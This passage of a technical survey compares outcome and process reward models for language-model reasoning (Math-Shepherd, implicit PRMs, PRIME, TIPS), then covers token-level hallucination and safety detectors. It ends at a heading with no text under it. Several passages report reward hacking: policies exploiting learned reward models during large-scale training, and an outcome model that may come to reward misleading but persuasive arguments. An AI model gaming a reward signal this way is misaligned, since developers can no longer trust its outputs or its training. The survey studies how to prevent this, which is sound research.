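The two kinds of training led to similar final-answer error rates. This favours outcome supervision, which used 1 to 4 tokens of supervision per problem, while the written solutions used hundreds. But the model trained on final answers made many more reasoning mistakes in solutions that reached the correct answer. In one problem, a man uses 6 face masks a day and the question is how many he uses every two days. The model's solution included the false statement "there are 2 days in a day", then multiplied 6 by 2 to get the correct answer, 12.

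This is the main objection to labelling only results. A pupil would learn nothing from that solution, and poor reasoning can matter even to people who need only the answer. When the researchers let the systems skip the 30% of problems on which the reward model was least confident, final-answer error fell about fivefold for the model trained on written solutions, but only threefold for the one trained on final answers. They suggest that a reward model's confidence is more reliable when the steps are sound, but they did not test this.

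The table is weaker evidence for step labels than it looks. In the process condition, the model learned by imitating good solutions rather than from judgments of steps. Only the last two rows compare an ORM with a PRM on the same language model, and the differences there are small. The PRM also started from the ORM's parameters before it learned from 1,560 solutions with step labels, so its training used both kinds of label.

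The trace errors are also noisy. The 12.4% figure is an average over annotators. It would be 2.1% if an error counted only when both annotators found it, and 22.8% if it counted when either one did.

### How an ORM can reward better reasoning

The same experiments offer a reply to the objection. In the outcome condition above, any solution with the right answer could enter the training data. Uesato and colleagues also tried selecting for training the solution that an ORM scored highest. This added no step labels, because the ORM had learned only from final answers. With an ORM choosing the answers at test time in both cases, the trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5% and the final-answer error from 16.6% to 13.8%.

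In a similar comparison on the model that had started from human-written solutions, training with an ORM gave a final-answer error of 12.7% and a trace error of 3.4%, while training with a PRM gave 12.9% and 3.8%. Given the noise, the two did equally well.

An ORM's prediction of correctness can be a better training signal than correctness itself. The answer check accepts "2 days in a day" because the final number is 12. The ORM has no answer key, so it has to estimate from the text whether the number is right. Absurd steps usually lead to wrong answers, so the ORM can learn to give them low scores, even in the rare case where the answer is right.

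The ORM's predictions fit this explanation. They agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the final-answer labels the ORM was trained on. Part of this difference is expected because the first steps of a failed solution are often correct, and the outcome label counts them all as failures. However, Uesato and colleagues found similar results for the last step alone, where the whole solution is visible and correct early steps can't explain the difference.

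*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same principle to a reward model that writes out its reasoning. The model judges each step and the whole solution, but training rewards it only for its judgment of the whole solution. If it has to follow the steps to judge the solution correctly, its judgments of the steps should improve too.

The case for response-level labels is strongest where wrong steps usually spoil the result. Uesato and colleagues expect this to be truer of mathematics than of other settings, where bad behaviour can improve the outcome. For example, if annotators prefer persuasive answers, an outcome reward model may learn to reward misleading arguments. Response-level labels can still work well outside mathematics, as Lee and colleagues found when they compared outcome and process reward models in 14 domains.

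### Fitting step rewards to totals

A theoretical result supports the idea that whole-response labels contain enough information to assess individual steps. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, consider a solution $\tau$ with $H$ steps. The situation before step $h$ is $s_h$, the step taken is $a_h$, and it earns a reward $r^\star(s_h,a_h)$ that nobody observes. The only label is the total:

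$$R = \sum_{h=1}^{H} r^\star(s_h,a_h)$$

Their method looks through a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions for the one whose totals best fit the labels. It uses least squares, which means that it minimizes the sum of the squared differences:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}} \sum_{(\tau,R)\in\mathcal{D}} \left(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h) - R\right)^2$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of labelled solutions. We can learn something about steps from totals. For example, suppose every solution starts with A or B and ends with X or Y, and the reward for the second step doesn't depend on the first.

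| First step | Second step | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | X | 0.7 |
| A | Y | 0.3 |
| B | X | 0.6 |

X must be worth 0.4 more than Y, and A 0.1 more than B, so the missing combination, B followed by Y, must total 0.2. The individual rewards are still uncertain, since A could be worth 0.3 and X 0.4, or A 0.2 and X 0.5. But these errors cancel in the total, and A followed by X is the best solution in either case. Likewise, the theorem guarantees an accurate estimate of a policy's average total reward, but not of each step's reward.

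The estimate becomes less reliable if a new policy $\pi$ often takes steps that are rare in the data. Call the policy that produced the data $\pi_{\text{off}}$. Let $P_{\text{new}}(h,s,a)$ be the probability that $\pi$ is in situation $s$ before step $h$ and then takes step $a$, and let $P_{\text{old}}(h,s,a)$ be the same probability for $\pi_{\text{off}}$. The coverage coefficient is

$$C_{\text{sa}}(\pi,\pi_{\text{off}}) = \sup_{h,\,s,\,a}\; \frac{P_{\text{new}}(h,s,a)}{P_{\text{old}}(h,s,a)}$$

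The coefficient is the largest ratio, across all situations and steps, of how often the new policy takes a step to how often the old policy took it. If the new policy takes a step in 20% of its solutions and the old one took it in 1%, the coefficient is at least 20. If the new policy takes a step that never appears in the data, the coefficient is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

Earlier analyses suggested that learning from totals would require good coverage of complete solutions, which is much harder to achieve. Suppose a task involves 10 choices between two options. The old policy chooses at random and the new one always takes the better option. At each choice, the new policy takes the better option twice as often as the old one, but it produces the full sequence of better options $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as often. If the situation before each choice doesn't depend on earlier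 choices, the coefficient in the theorem is 2.

Let $J(\pi)$ be the true average total reward of the new policy and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ the average according to the fitted rewards. The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}(\pi,\pi_{\text{off}})\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{|\mathcal{D}|}}$$

Here $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the number of labelled solutions, and $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The theorem assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates.

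### What "no harder" means

Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps, but those factors can be large. With the other terms fixed, going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies their error bound by $10^{3/2} \approx 32$. The bound shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so keeping it constant would take $10^3 = 1{,}000$ times as many labelled solutions, for example 10 million instead of 10,000.

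The theorem shows that, with good coverage, the amount of data needed doesn't have to grow exponentially with the number of steps. It doesn't show that response-level labels are as efficient as step labels, or that the thousandfold increase is necessary. It gives only an upper bound on the error, up to a constant, and the actual error may be much smaller. Jia and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis could remove the polynomial factors.

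The "other terms" may also not stay fixed for a language model, because the situation in which it writes each token includes all the text so far. In the task with 10 choices, the text before the last choice would record the first nine, so the coverage coefficient would be 1,024. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that for language models treated token by token, step coverage essentially becomes coverage of the whole response. The usual guarantees for step labels depend on the same coefficient, so they have the same problem. The comparison between the two kinds of label still holds, but in that case neither guarantee is very useful.

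The theorem doesn't resolve the objection about wrong reasoning either. It assumes that the label is the sum of the step rewards, so a bad step would lower the total. When the label comes from checking the final answer, a bad step need not lower it, as in the face mask problem.

It also applies only to a fixed set of data, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy usually generates new responses as it learns. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied that setting in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* and found that outcome rewards are almost as efficient as step rewards if a related coverage condition holds. But they also constructed problems with only two steps in which the number of attempts a learner needs grows roughly as $d^2$ with step rewards and exponentially in $d$ with outcome rewards, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of the reward function.

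Chen and colleagues also found that the common practice of fitting a reward model to totals and then using it to guide exploration can fail altogether, because the policy may never visit the situations that would reveal the model's mistakes. Their algorithm avoids this by estimating the rewards and their long-term consequences together.

### Why DeepSeek did without PRMs

In practice, the best-known case against PRMs comes from Guo and colleagues, who list them among the unsuccessful attempts in developing R1. They give three reasons:

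- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to decide whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and collecting human labels doesn't scale well.
- A learned PRM leads to reward hacking, in which the policy finds ways to get high scores without doing the task well. Retraining the PRM takes more compute and complicates the training process.

*DeepSeek-R1* also reports that PRMs are good at ranking several responses and can help guide a search, but concludes that these advantages were limited compared with the compute that a PRM added to large-scale reinforcement learning. The paper adds that its failures with PRMs don't mean they can't produce good reasoning models. It gives no results comparing a PRM with an answer check at equal compute, so it documents a developer's experience more than a controlled comparison.

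The first two reasons are about step labels, but the third applies to any learned reward model. For reasoning tasks, Guo and colleagues used neither PRMs nor ORMs, because they had seen policies exploit both in large-scale training. R1 is therefore evidence for checking results with a program, not for training an ORM on response-level labels.

This weakens the reply to the objection about wrong reasoning, because that reply depends on training a model against an ORM. Uesato and colleagues did so for five rounds of selection and fine-tuning, whereas R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning. Training that long against an ORM would give a policy far more opportunity to find the ORM's weaknesses, so the method may not reduce reasoning errors at large scale as it did at small scale.

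Outcome rewards also left R1-Zero's reasoning hard to read, and the model sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same response. For R1, Guo and colleagues added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which slightly reduced performance. This reward is a single score for the whole chain of reasoning, so a developer can influence how a model reasons without labelling individual steps.

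For tasks without a reliable check, such as writing, DeepSeek used learned reward models. It trained one on 66,000 preference pairs, which are also response-level labels. Guo and colleagues used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final training stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. Response-level labels thus avoided reward hacking only where a program or a reference answer could replace the reward model.

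### After R1

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a later report on a model from the Chinese company StepFun, describes a similar approach. Its rewards vary by task, but all judge complete responses. Programs check logic, code and instruction following, while models verify answers in science and mathematics. For tasks without a checkable answer, a reward model compares the response with a fixed reference response.

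StepFun uses a language model to judge whether a research report satisfies each criterion in a list. It merged the model's three grades into two because the middle grade, "partially satisfied", often didn't match experts' preferences. This doesn't show that StepFun tried process reward models and found them worse, and one developer's report isn't enough to establish what other large developers do.

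Researchers have also continued to look for denser rewards. *VeriGate* (2026) takes for granted that process supervision is useful and asks how to add it without losing the reliability of answer checks. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, calls outcome checks the safest but sparsest signal. One of its alternatives is on-policy distillation. The policy writes a response, a teacher model computes how likely it would have been to write each token, and training moves the policy's probabilities towards the teacher's. This provides a signal at every token without step labels, but the policy can also learn the teacher's mistakes.

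## Reward models that derive step scores from whole-response labels

DeepSeek objected to process reward models (PRMs) partly because it is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic judgments may be poor, and human annotation doesn't scale. A third group of researchers tries to compute step scores from outcome labels alone, which a program can often supply. Zheng and colleagues use the name "implicit PRM" for many reward models that need no step labels, while other papers reserve it for one method based on a ratio of probabilities.

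### Sampling continuations from each step

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To label a step, they give a language model, the completer, the problem and the solution up to that step. The completer writes $N$ continuations, and a program compares each final answer $a_j$ with the reference answer $a^\star$. The result can be a hard or a soft label:

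$$y_{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a_j = a^\star \text{ for at least one } j\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\quad y_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(a_j = a^\star)$$

This is called Monte Carlo labelling because it estimates a probability by random sampling. Suppose the problem is 18 × 25, which equals 450, and the completer writes four continuations from each step of a faulty solution.

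| Step | Correct? | Continuations reaching 450 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 18 × 25 = 18 × 100 ÷ 4 | Yes | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2. 18 × 100 = 1,800 | Yes | 4 of 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. 1,800 ÷ 4 = 400 | No | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 4. The answer is 400 | No | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 |

After step 3, one continuation redoes the division and gets 450. One success is enough to give step 3 a hard label of 1, so the hard labels place the first error at step 4, one step late. Step 1 is correct, but its soft label is below 1 because one continuation went wrong later.

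More sampling doesn't solve this. As $N$ grows, the soft label approaches

$$V(x_{1:t}) = P(\text{correct final answer} \mid x_{1:t},\ \text{completer})$$

which is the probability of future success from that point. It depends on the completer's ability as well as on the step. The hard label can even get worse. If the completer recovers from a particular wrong step 10% of the time, the chance that the step gets a hard label of 1 is $1-0.9^4 \approx 34\%$ with four continuations and 57% with eight. The opposite mistake becomes rarer. If the completer succeeds from a correct step only 20% of the time, the chance of a label of 0 falls from 41% to 17%.

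Wang and colleagues found signs of this trade-off when they labelled 160 steps from GSM8K solutions by hand. The hard labels matched the manual labels 86% of the time with four continuations, but less often with more continuations, a drop they attributed to false positives.

The labels were still useful. The researchers trained a PRM on them and an outcome reward model (ORM) only on whether final answers were correct, then used each to pick the best of 256 solutions. Across three models that generated solutions, the PRM's choices were correct more often than the ORM's, by 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points on GSM8K and 1.7 to 4.1 on MATH. Reinforcement learning with step rewards from a PRM raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% with an ORM. Neither reward model needed human step labels, although computing the PRM's labels took eight continuations per step.

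The method needs a way to grade new text. In mathematics, any number of continuations can be checked against a reference answer, but if the only label is a person's preference between two finished essays, nobody knows how that person would have judged a different ending.

### How Monte Carlo labels go wrong

Zhang and colleagues, the Qwen team at Alibaba, argue that training on these labels turns a PRM into a value model. A PRM should judge whether the current step is correct, whereas a value model forecasts whether the solution will succeed. In their comparison of label sources, the PRM trained on continuations was the worst on average at finding the first wrong step. The F1 scores for each part of ProcessBench show that this depends on difficulty:

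| Source of step labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 |
| Language model as judge | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 |
| Human annotators | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |

The first two PRMs were trained on the same 860,000 solutions, so only their labels differed. The human labels were for other solutions. The PRM trained on labels from continuations did best on school problems and by far the worst on olympiad problems, where it often raised false alarms. It flagged an error in 59% of the error-free OlympiadBench solutions, compared with 3% for the PRM trained on the judge's labels. This would be expected if the completer often fails on hard problems even from a correct step.

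Monte Carlo labels also miss faulty reasoning that ends in the right answer. When Zhang and colleagues tested PRMs on such solutions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model found the wrong step in 3.8% of them on average after training on the *Math-Shepherd* data, and in 38.2% after training on the human-labeled PRM800K. This may help explain why the PRM trained on human labels did worse at choosing among eight solutions. That test counts any solution with the right answer as a success, so a PRM loses points if it rejects one for its reasoning.

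Step scores that forecast the final result also need a different aggregation rule. Multiplying scores makes sense if each is the probability that one step is correct. But successive forecasts all concern the same result, so multiplying them counts the same uncertainty several times. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for PRMs trained on continuations, while the product or minimum worked better for PRMs trained on labels from people or a judge.

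One team kept a solution for training only if the labels from continuations and from a 72-billion-parameter judge agreed on where the error was. About 40% of the data survived, and a process reward model (PRM) trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. With a larger dataset filtered the same way, the team's 7-billion-parameter PRM reached an average F1 of 73.5 and also beat majority voting at choosing among eight solutions. However, this method needs a model to judge every step, so its step scores no longer come from outcome labels alone.

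Self-correction can also make step labels too high, because continuations from a mistaken step may well fix the mistake and succeed. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) lowers the labels of such steps, then uses the PRM's own confidence to correct other labels during training. *FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses no continuations. It derives provisional step labels from the final outcome and adds a "buffer probability" to the training to absorb errors in them. Its PRM averaged 53.0 on ProcessBench, against 28.9 for one trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data. Allowing for errors in the labels may therefore matter as much as using more compute to produce them.

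### Splitting a ratio of probabilities

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, need only a set of responses with outcome labels. They train an ORM, but change how it computes its score. In place of an added scoring layer, the score of a response $y$ is

$$r_\theta(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability the model being trained gives the response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability from a frozen reference model, and $\beta$ is a constant. With the cross-entropy loss, $\sigma(r_\theta(y))$ is the estimated probability that the response is correct. Training therefore makes correct responses more likely than under the reference model, and incorrect ones less likely.

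A language model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, each given the text before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum:

$$r_\theta(y) = \sum_{i} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid y_{<i})}$$

Each term is the reward for one token, and the reward for a step is the sum over its tokens. In the answer about CC, suppose the reference model gives "02" a probability of 0.4 and the trained model gives it 0.1. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value Yuan and colleagues used, the token's reward is $0.05 \ln 0.25 \approx -0.07$. If both models give a token the same probability, its reward is 0.

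This split is possible for any two language models, so it doesn't by itself make the token rewards meaningful. Yuan and colleagues therefore prove a result about the running total $q_t$, the sum of the first $t$ token rewards:

$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\, e^{r_\theta(y)/\beta} \,\middle|\, y_{\le t} \right]$$

The expectation is over the ways in which the reference model might finish the response. To see why the equation holds, note that $e^{r_\theta(y)/\beta}$ is just $\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. This ratio has one factor for the first $t$ tokens, which is the same for every continuation, and one for the rest. The average of the second factor is

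$$\sum_{\text{continuations}} \pi_{\text{ref}} \cdot \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} = \sum_{\text{continuations}} \pi_\theta = 1$$

Only the factor for the first $t$ tokens remains, and $\beta$ times its logarithm is $q_t$.

The running total is thus a kind of average over possible endings, dominated by high scores and computed without sampling. If one of four equally likely continuations would score 1 and the others 0, this average is 0.93 for $\beta = 0.05$, while the ordinary mean is 0.25 and the maximum is 1. Yuan and colleagues prove that it always lies between the mean and the maximum, which correspond to soft and hard Monte Carlo labels, and argue that it could reduce the errors of both. But the equation relates $q_t$ only to the model's own score for complete responses, and that score may be wrong. Like a Monte Carlo label, $q_t$ also depends on where a step might lead, so it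 can be high after a wrong step if a good ending is still possible.

The researchers trained on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each, and tested the model by best-of-N on MATH. The model outperformed their own version of *Math-Shepherd*, a method whose step labels took about 39 times as much compute to collect as training an ORM. Adding those step labels to the implicit model's training did not improve it further. Best-of-N only tests whether a reward model picks right answers, so these results are limited evidence that the step scores are accurate. Zhang and colleagues tested two public PRMs built this way on finding the first wrong step, and both had an average F1 of about 31, well below the 56.5 of their PRM trained on human labels.

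### Updating the reward model during training

In reinforcement learning, a policy can learn to exploit a fixed reward model. PRIME ("process reinforcement through implicit rewards") keeps updating the reward model on the policy's new responses. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the policy writes several responses to each prompt, and only their outcomes are labeled. These labels train the implicit process reward model (PRM) by cross-entropy, and the PRM's log-ratios supply the token rewards.

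PRIME combines token rewards with the outcome reward to set how strongly each token is reinforced. The outcome term is a response's outcome reward minus the average outcome reward of the other responses to the same prompt. If one of four responses is correct, its outcome term is $1 - 0 = 1$, while each incorrect response gets $0 - \tfrac{1}{3} = -\tfrac{1}{3}$. The token rewards then create differences within a response. PRIME partly addresses DeepSeek's complaint that a PRM needs retraining, because reinforcement learning with answer checks already produces the necessary labels, although the retraining still takes compute.

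PRIME only works with outcomes that are either right or wrong, as *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) points out. That paper's method learns from preferences between two attempts at a task. It adds up the log-ratios of the steps in each attempt and uses the difference between the two sums to predict the probability that the first attempt is better.

Agents also receive text they did not write, such as search results or a customer's replies. In *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, Oh, Li and colleagues (2026) show that the log-ratio then no longer equals the reward. For an optimally trained policy, it equals the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the average action in the same situation. They compute the score by comparing a released model with an earlier version from before reinforcement learning, without training a reward model. When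 they used this score to choose among eight attempts by Qwen3.5-9B, the average success rate on four agent benchmarks was 62.1%, compared with 54.7% for a typical attempt. They selected the best aggregation rule for each task, but report that a single rule for all tasks also beat the alternatives.

### Forecasts that agree from token to token

Another approach trains the score at every token to predict the final score. Suppose a model has written that CC was "born in 20", half of its continuations give the right year, and the rest of the answer is always correct. The prediction should be 0.5 here, then rise to 1 if the next token is "01" or fall to 0 if it is "02". The fall shows where the error is, even though only the whole answer has a label.

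The average of the two later forecasts is 0.5, the same as the earlier one. Maystre, Barello and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency*, turn this property into a training method. If $p_t$ is the forecast after $t$ tokens, it should satisfy

$$p_t = \mathbb{E}\left[\,p_{t+1} \mid y_{\le t}\,\right]$$

OpenAI's early verifiers learned forecasts in a simpler way, by copying the outcome label onto every token. With unlimited data, this would give the same result. With limited data, the early labels are noisy, because "born in 20" has a target of 1 in some answers and 0 in others. Maystre and colleagues replace part of the copied label with the model's own later forecasts:

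$$z_t = \lambda^{T-t}\, o + (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t} \lambda^{k-1}\, p_{t+k}$$

Here $z_t$ is the training target at token $t$, $o$ is the outcome label, $T$ is the number of tokens and $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. The target is the copied label when $\lambda = 1$ and the next forecast when $\lambda = 0$, but the last token's target is always the label. Using forecasts as targets lets the model share information across responses. If two solutions begin differently but reach the same intermediate result, what the model learns about one ending improves its forecasts for both beginnings.

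The researchers tested the method on text classification and on GSM8K solutions from a small Qwen model. After eight tokens, the area under the curve (AUC) for telling correct solutions from incorrect ones was almost 0.7. They then started twice as many solutions as they needed and dropped the lower-scoring half after ten tokens. This matched the accuracy of ordinary best-of-N with 23% to 33% fewer tokens. Early scores can therefore save compute, but the first eight tokens rarely contain a mistake, so a low score at that stage mostly reflects the risk of a later one.

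Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, applies the idea to reward models that learn from preferences. The usual loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ depends only on the scores at the last token of each response. Nikulkov, a researcher at Meta, adds two penalties for each response:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + a_1 \sum_{k<K} \left(r_k - \bar r_K\right)^2 + a_2 \sum_{k<K} \left(r_k - \bar r_{k+1}\right)^2$$

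The score after token $k$ is $r_k$, the last token is $K$, and a bar marks a score that training treats as a fixed target. The first penalty moves each score towards the final score, and the second moves each score towards the one after it. These penalties match the two standard ways of training a value function in reinforcement learning, which explains the paper's title.

Nikulkov trained on ordinary preference pairs and measured how often the reward model scored the right response higher when given only the first half of each response. This rate rose from 60.1% to 88.9% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, with no loss of accuracy on full responses, but only from 52.3% to 57.6% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. In one example, a response listed the first ten Fibonacci numbers but had 10 in place of 8. The score dropped sharply at the wrong number, then partly recovered over the correct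 numbers that followed.

On ProcessBench, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with these penalties on mathematics solutions had an average F1 of 44.9, compared with 43.2 for an implicit PRM trained on the same data. The F1 fell to 23.7 when Nikulkov trained the model on general preferences instead, so the outcome labels must concern the kind of fault the local scores are meant to find. Nikulkov acknowledges that the scores only approximate the expected result and do not measure the quality of the text so far.

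### Rewarding the verdict on a whole solution

The fourth method gets its step judgments from written reasoning. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* calls it thinking-induced process supervision (TIPS). A language model writes a critique of a solution and then labels each step and the final answer, but it earns a reward only for labeling the final answer correctly. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares several critiques of the same solution and reinforces every token of the successful ones, including their unchecked step labels.

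The researchers support this with a bound from information theory. Let $D$ be the true outcome, $Y$ the true step labels, $Z$ the critique, and $B$ what the model has worked out before it writes the critique. If the model's verdict is wrong with probability $e$, then

$$I(Z;Y \mid B) \;\ge\; H(D \mid B) - H(e) - H(D \mid Y,B)$$

The left side is the information the critique contains about the steps, and $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose the outcome is uncertain by 0.9 bits beforehand, the verdict is wrong 10% of the time, and the step labels fully determine the outcome. The critique must then contain at least $0.9 - 0.47 = 0.43$ bits about the steps. It may still not locate the error, because even a correct critique that consists only of "there is a mistake somewhere" provides information about the steps.

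In practice, the critiques got better at finding errors. The researchers used 3,200 solutions with outcome labels and compared TIPS with other methods on the same model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

| Training | Average F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|
| None, prompted to judge each step | 63.8 |
| Monte Carlo labels with noise reduction | 61.7 |
| Implicit rewards, 197,000 solutions | 41.5 |
| TIPS, 3,200 solutions | 77.7 |

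The version of the model built for longer reasoning improved from 60.3 to 85.2, scoring higher than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 did when prompted as judges. It improved much less at choosing the best of eight solutions, from 72.8% to 73.3%. Two annotators checked the Instruct model's critiques of 60 solutions and found that it had located the first error correctly in 47 and had also explained the error correctly in 38.

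The untrained model's score suggests that it already had much of the skill that TIPS strengthened. When the Instruct model gave its labels without a critique, it scored 47.5 before training, and training added only 0.7 points. The critiques also make TIPS slower because they average about 1,800 tokens per solution, while the two rival methods in the table don't need to generate text.

The gains were smaller for agents. On a benchmark of agents' mistakes, the longer-reasoning model's accuracy in finding the first error rose from 43.7% to 49.1%. The researchers point out that an agent can fail by leaving something out or exploring unproductively, without taking any clearly wrong step. Judging the outcome then depends less on checking each step.

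When the base model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, outcome accuracy rose quickly during training, but F1 on ProcessBench peaked early and then declined. A version of the model that had also learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved on both measures. The researchers suspect that the first model learned to predict whether a solution was wrong without properly checking the steps. A developer with only outcome labels could not see this decline directly, so the researchers suggest stopping training when outcome accuracy levels off and the critiques start to get shorter. This helped limit the decline in their experiments.

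## Detectors that derive token scores from whole-response labels

A detector for false or harmful statements usually has to learn from one response and one label, without a program to check sampled continuations. Most training methods therefore rely on the aggregation rule to determine which token scores the label corrects.

### A bag of tokens

This kind of problem is called multiple-instance learning. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, explain it in terms of bags. A bag is a set of related instances, here the tokens of a response, and only the bag has a label. A positive label means that at least one instance is positive, and a negative label means that none is. If $y_i$ is the unknown label of token $i$, the label of the response is

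$$y = \max_i\, y_i$$

A negative label on a 28-token answer means that all 28 tokens are fine, while a positive label means only that at least one is not.

Suppose a user asks when CC was born and the model replies "Born in 2002", which is wrong. A partly trained detector gives the tokens "Born", "in", "20" and "02" scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2. Their mean is 0.325 and their maximum is 0.9. Suppose it also gives these four scores to the correct reply, "Born in 2001". The cross-entropy losses are:

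| Reply | Loss under the mean | Loss under the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, label 1 | 1.12 | 0.11 |
| Correct, label 0 | 0.39 | 2.30 |

The wrong reply has a large loss under the mean because its three low scores outweigh the high one. The correction raises all four scores, including those of "Born" and "in". Under the maximum, the loss is already small, and the correction raises only the score of "20". For the correct reply, the mean lowers all four scores a little, while the maximum lowers only the score of "20", but by a lot.

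The maximum fits the definition of a bag better, since one wrong token makes a response wrong, but it is harder to train with. A language model processes tokens from left to right, so its activations at "20" are identical in both replies, and the detector has to give "20" the same score in each. If every token's score could move independently, the wrong reply would push "20" up and the correct one would push it down until it settled at 0.5. The wrong token, "02", would never be updated, because its score is never the highest. Training with the mean would raise "02" and lower "01" from the start.

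A real detector applies the same weights to every token, so the score of "02" can still change. But the result of training can depend on which tokens happened to score highest early on, and the highest-scoring token may change from one update to the next.

### Selecting the highest-scoring tokens

One compromise is to use several of the highest-scoring tokens. In the hallucination detector from Niu and colleagues, the number selected from an answer of $l$ tokens is $k = \lfloor 0.1\,l \rfloor + 1$. Training compares a hallucinated answer with a correct one. If $\bar s_{+}$ and $\bar s_{-}$ are the average scores of their selected tokens, and scores are not negative, the loss is

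$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{top-}k} = 1 - \bar s_{+} + \bar s_{-}$$

The tokens selected from the correct answer are those that look most like hallucinations, so training focuses on the most likely false alarms. A second term, $(s_i - s_{i-1})^2$, penalizes differences between the scores of neighbouring tokens.

The researchers compared this selection with detectors that always use the same position in the answer. The table gives the AUC for telling hallucinated answers from correct ones on two question sets, TriviaQA and SQuAD.

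| Tokens used | Llama, TriviaQA | Llama, SQuAD | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.849 | 0.774 | 0.844 | 0.799 |
| Last | 0.890 | 0.804 | 0.873 | 0.825 |
| Selected | 0.897 | 0.826 | 0.903 | 0.837 |

Selection was best in every case, but its lead over the last token was at most 0.03 AUC. The answers averaged only 10 to 17.5 tokens, so the method usually selected two tokens, and the last token was never far from the error. The full method also scales the activations by a measure of how consistent the model's answers are across repeated attempts at the same question. Without this scaling, the AUC with selected tokens fell by 0.02 to 0.043, which on average is more than the gain from selecting tokens.

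### Weighted averages

Instead of including some tokens and ignoring the rest, a detector can give each token a weight. Researchers call this step pooling. Let $z_i$ be the score of token $i$ before the sigmoid, known as its logit. Softmax pooling computes

$$\text{score} = \sum_i a_i z_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\phi}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\phi}}$$

The temperature $\phi$ controls how far the weights favour high-scoring tokens. A very high temperature gives the mean and a very low one gives the maximum. For "Born in 2002", the weights would be:

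| Rule | "Born" | "in" | "20" | "02" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Softmax, $\phi = 5$ | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Top two tokens | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Softmax, $\phi = 1$ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Maximum | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Attention pooling learns the weights separately from the scores. It has one vector $q$ that determines how much each token counts and another, $v$, that determines its score:

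$$\text{score} = \sum_i a_i\, v^\top h_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{q^\top h_i}}{\sum_j e^{q^\top h_j}}$$

A token can therefore have a high score but hardly affect the result. *Safe responses matter* (2026), for example, uses attention pooling in a safety detector. It treats a response as harmful when enough of its tokens carry harmful signals, which relaxes the usual rule that one such token is enough.

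Among the best averaging rules in McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes probes, attention led on the development data, with an average AUC above 0.95, and softmax with $\phi = 5$ was slightly ahead on the test data. Neither beat the plain mean by much, and the mean did best when there were few training examples. The maximum did nearly as well as these rules on one set of medical conversations, perhaps because specific words determined the stakes there.

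### Pooling over very long texts

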